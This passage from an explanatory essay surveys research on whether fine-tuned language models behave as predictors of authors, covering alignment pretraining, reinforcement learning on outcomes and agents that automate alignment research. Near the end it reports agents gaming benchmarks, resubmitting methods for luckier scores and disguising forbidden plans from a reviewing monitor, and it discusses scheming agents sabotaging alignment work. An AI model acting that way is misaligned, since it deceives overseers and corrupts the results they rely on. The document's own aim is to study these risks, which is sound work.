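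A good predictor would treat the coin as fair. Marks and colleagues mention several explanations, including that the Assistant's traits carry over into everything the model writes. Whatever the cause, the result is a problem for anyone who wants forecasts from a fine-tuned model, because if its preferences can shift the odds it gives a coin toss, they might also shift its prediction of which research program succeeds.

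Other studies have found some internal features that exist only after post-training, though in one study these made up less than 1% of all features. Outside the chat format, fine-tuned models still mostly write like base models. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats with no chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a data file and completed the file.

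### Text about misaligned AIs

Post-training teaches a chatbot's underlying model that the Assistant is an AI. A user who worries that the model may be predicting an AI author therefore already knows that it is, and what matters is how the model expects AIs to behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether this expectation depends on the descriptions of AIs in the training data.

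Tice and colleagues trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, each on about 550 billion tokens. One version used ordinary data, and another used ordinary data with most text about AI removed. The other two used ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AIs behaving badly in one case and well in the other. The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. The scenarios came from articles and textbooks, and the synthetic documents covered only the article scenarios.

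| Training data | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples had a large effect, including on scenarios that no synthetic document covered, and worked better than filtering. The evidence that bad examples cause bad behavior is much weaker. The 51% rate of misaligned actions is close to the 50% expected from random guessing, so it doesn't show a preference for them, and the added documents made no difference on the textbook scenarios.

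Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, first on example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on text about well-behaved AIs chose misaligned actions 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on ordinary data. What a model learns about AIs in pretraining can therefore survive fine-tuning. But the model pretrained on text about misaligned AIs also behaved better than the ordinary one after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier to remove in post-training.

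These models were small, each version was trained only once, and choosing between two described actions is very different from acting as an agent. The post-training also included no reinforcement learning on task outcomes, after which it is most doubtful that models still act as predictors.

### Training on outcomes

If a developer rewards a model only for solving a problem and lets it try anything, the reward doesn't depend on whether any person would have written the solution. Reinforcement learning can even produce a network that has no predicted author. Marks and colleagues point out that networks starting from random numbers have learned superhuman chess and Go this way, with no human games to imitate.

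Language models are first trained on human text, and several studies suggest that reinforcement learning mostly makes their existing abilities more reliable. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) describes growing evidence that current methods only sharpen what the base model can already do some of the time. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that training favors problems the base model already solves often and neglects those it rarely solves. It also cites work by Yue and colleagues, who gave models many attempts at each problem and found that training can reduce the number of problems solved at least once.

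That reduction fits neither pure conditioning nor pure maximization. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a KL penalty of weight β, the best model has exp(1/β) times the original odds of answering each problem correctly. Without the penalty, the best model solves every problem it can. No problem should become harder in either case, so the trained models must have fallen short of the optimum.

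*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) gives a clear case of the opposite result. The researchers built families of synthetic puzzles meant to require strategies outside the model's training data. On one family, with 742 training puzzles and 100 test puzzles, the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of them in 128 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning in several stages, it solved all of them. If its original success rate had been even one in 1,000, it should have solved about 12 of the 100 test puzzles at least once.

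The formula can accommodate this, since a β of about 0.07 is enough to raise a one-in-a-million solution to even odds. But calling the result a prediction explains very little, because the reward selected the strategy and probably no author in the data had used it. The repeated protein editing described earlier worked similarly, with each step making the next one reachable. The experiment covers one narrow kind of puzzle, and the starting model had already been instruction-tuned, so it doesn't show how often ordinary post-training has this effect.

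Marks and colleagues also cite evidence on both sides. In one study, language models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, while in another, small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles seemed to learn to solve them from scratch. They expect that much larger amounts of post-training will allow more behavior that doesn't come from any character. They hadn't noticed their account becoming less accurate during 2025, when post-training grew a great deal, but this is only an impression.

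### Agents that do alignment research

The original proposal was to have a model predict the research of a future community. By 2026, researchers were instead having trained agents do the research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten known problems, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours:

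1. An agent reads a survey of the literature and the results so far, then proposes a training method and writes it up.
2. A monitor checks the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using test data or copying a stronger model.
3. The agent trains a small model with the method for about 30 minutes on one processor.
4. A separate program scores the model on three to five benchmarks, and the agent tries again.

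The top-scoring method for each problem also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 researchers who had each worked on AI safety for at least a year. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and covered seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so some of the margin is luck.

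Agents that started from a human idea did no better than those that chose their own direction. Most agents stayed close to the literature. On sycophancy, for example, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on published work. The agents quickly and persistently tested variations of known methods, which is useful but falls well short of the 2,000 years of new discoveries in the textbook proposal.

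In a smaller study, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an automated audit of the same ten problems, compared with 72% for the released model. The best-performing data had only about 2,400 examples. The early version had already received some alignment training, and the audit covered only those ten problems.

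### Which worries carry over

The agent avoids several difficulties of the original proposal. It reads real papers, so nobody has to convince it that an invented textbook exists or that the year is 2050. It runs real experiments, so it doesn't have to work out their results in advance. And since the user isn't describing an improbable world, there is no improbable record that a hidden AI could have faked, and the odds calculation for such an AI doesn't apply.

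To the extent that the persona selection model is right, the agent's work is what the model expects from a certain kind of AI, so the character of that AI still matters. Post-training gives the model far more evidence about this character than one prompt can, so an ambitious request should change it less than it would without post-training. But in emergent misalignment, a little narrow training can change the character a lot, and rewarding an agent when it cheats might have the same effect.

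Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 proposed methods. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In other cases, agents built training data to resemble the benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan from the reviewer. This is the problem of luck and measurement error again, except that an agent can look for the errors on purpose. None of the methods they reported came from cheating, but they warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

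Training on outcomes also removes a safeguard that prediction was supposed to offer. Hubinger and colleagues hoped for a consequence-blind model, but that hope can't apply to an agent that earns its reward through the effects of its actions. The agent's ability also isn't limited to what some group of humans could do, so being able to do a task is no longer a sign that it works as a human would.

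The risk of research that looks right but is wrong is almost the same for fine-tuned models. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers agents that align their own successors. A scheming agent could sabotage the work, much as a manipulative AI might plant a flaw in a predicted textbook. Even honest agents could make systematic errors that neither they nor their human supervisors notice, because much of alignment research is hard to judge. Chen and colleagues avoided this by choosing problems that public benchmarks can measure, leaving out harder ones such as eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of the diamond in the vault.
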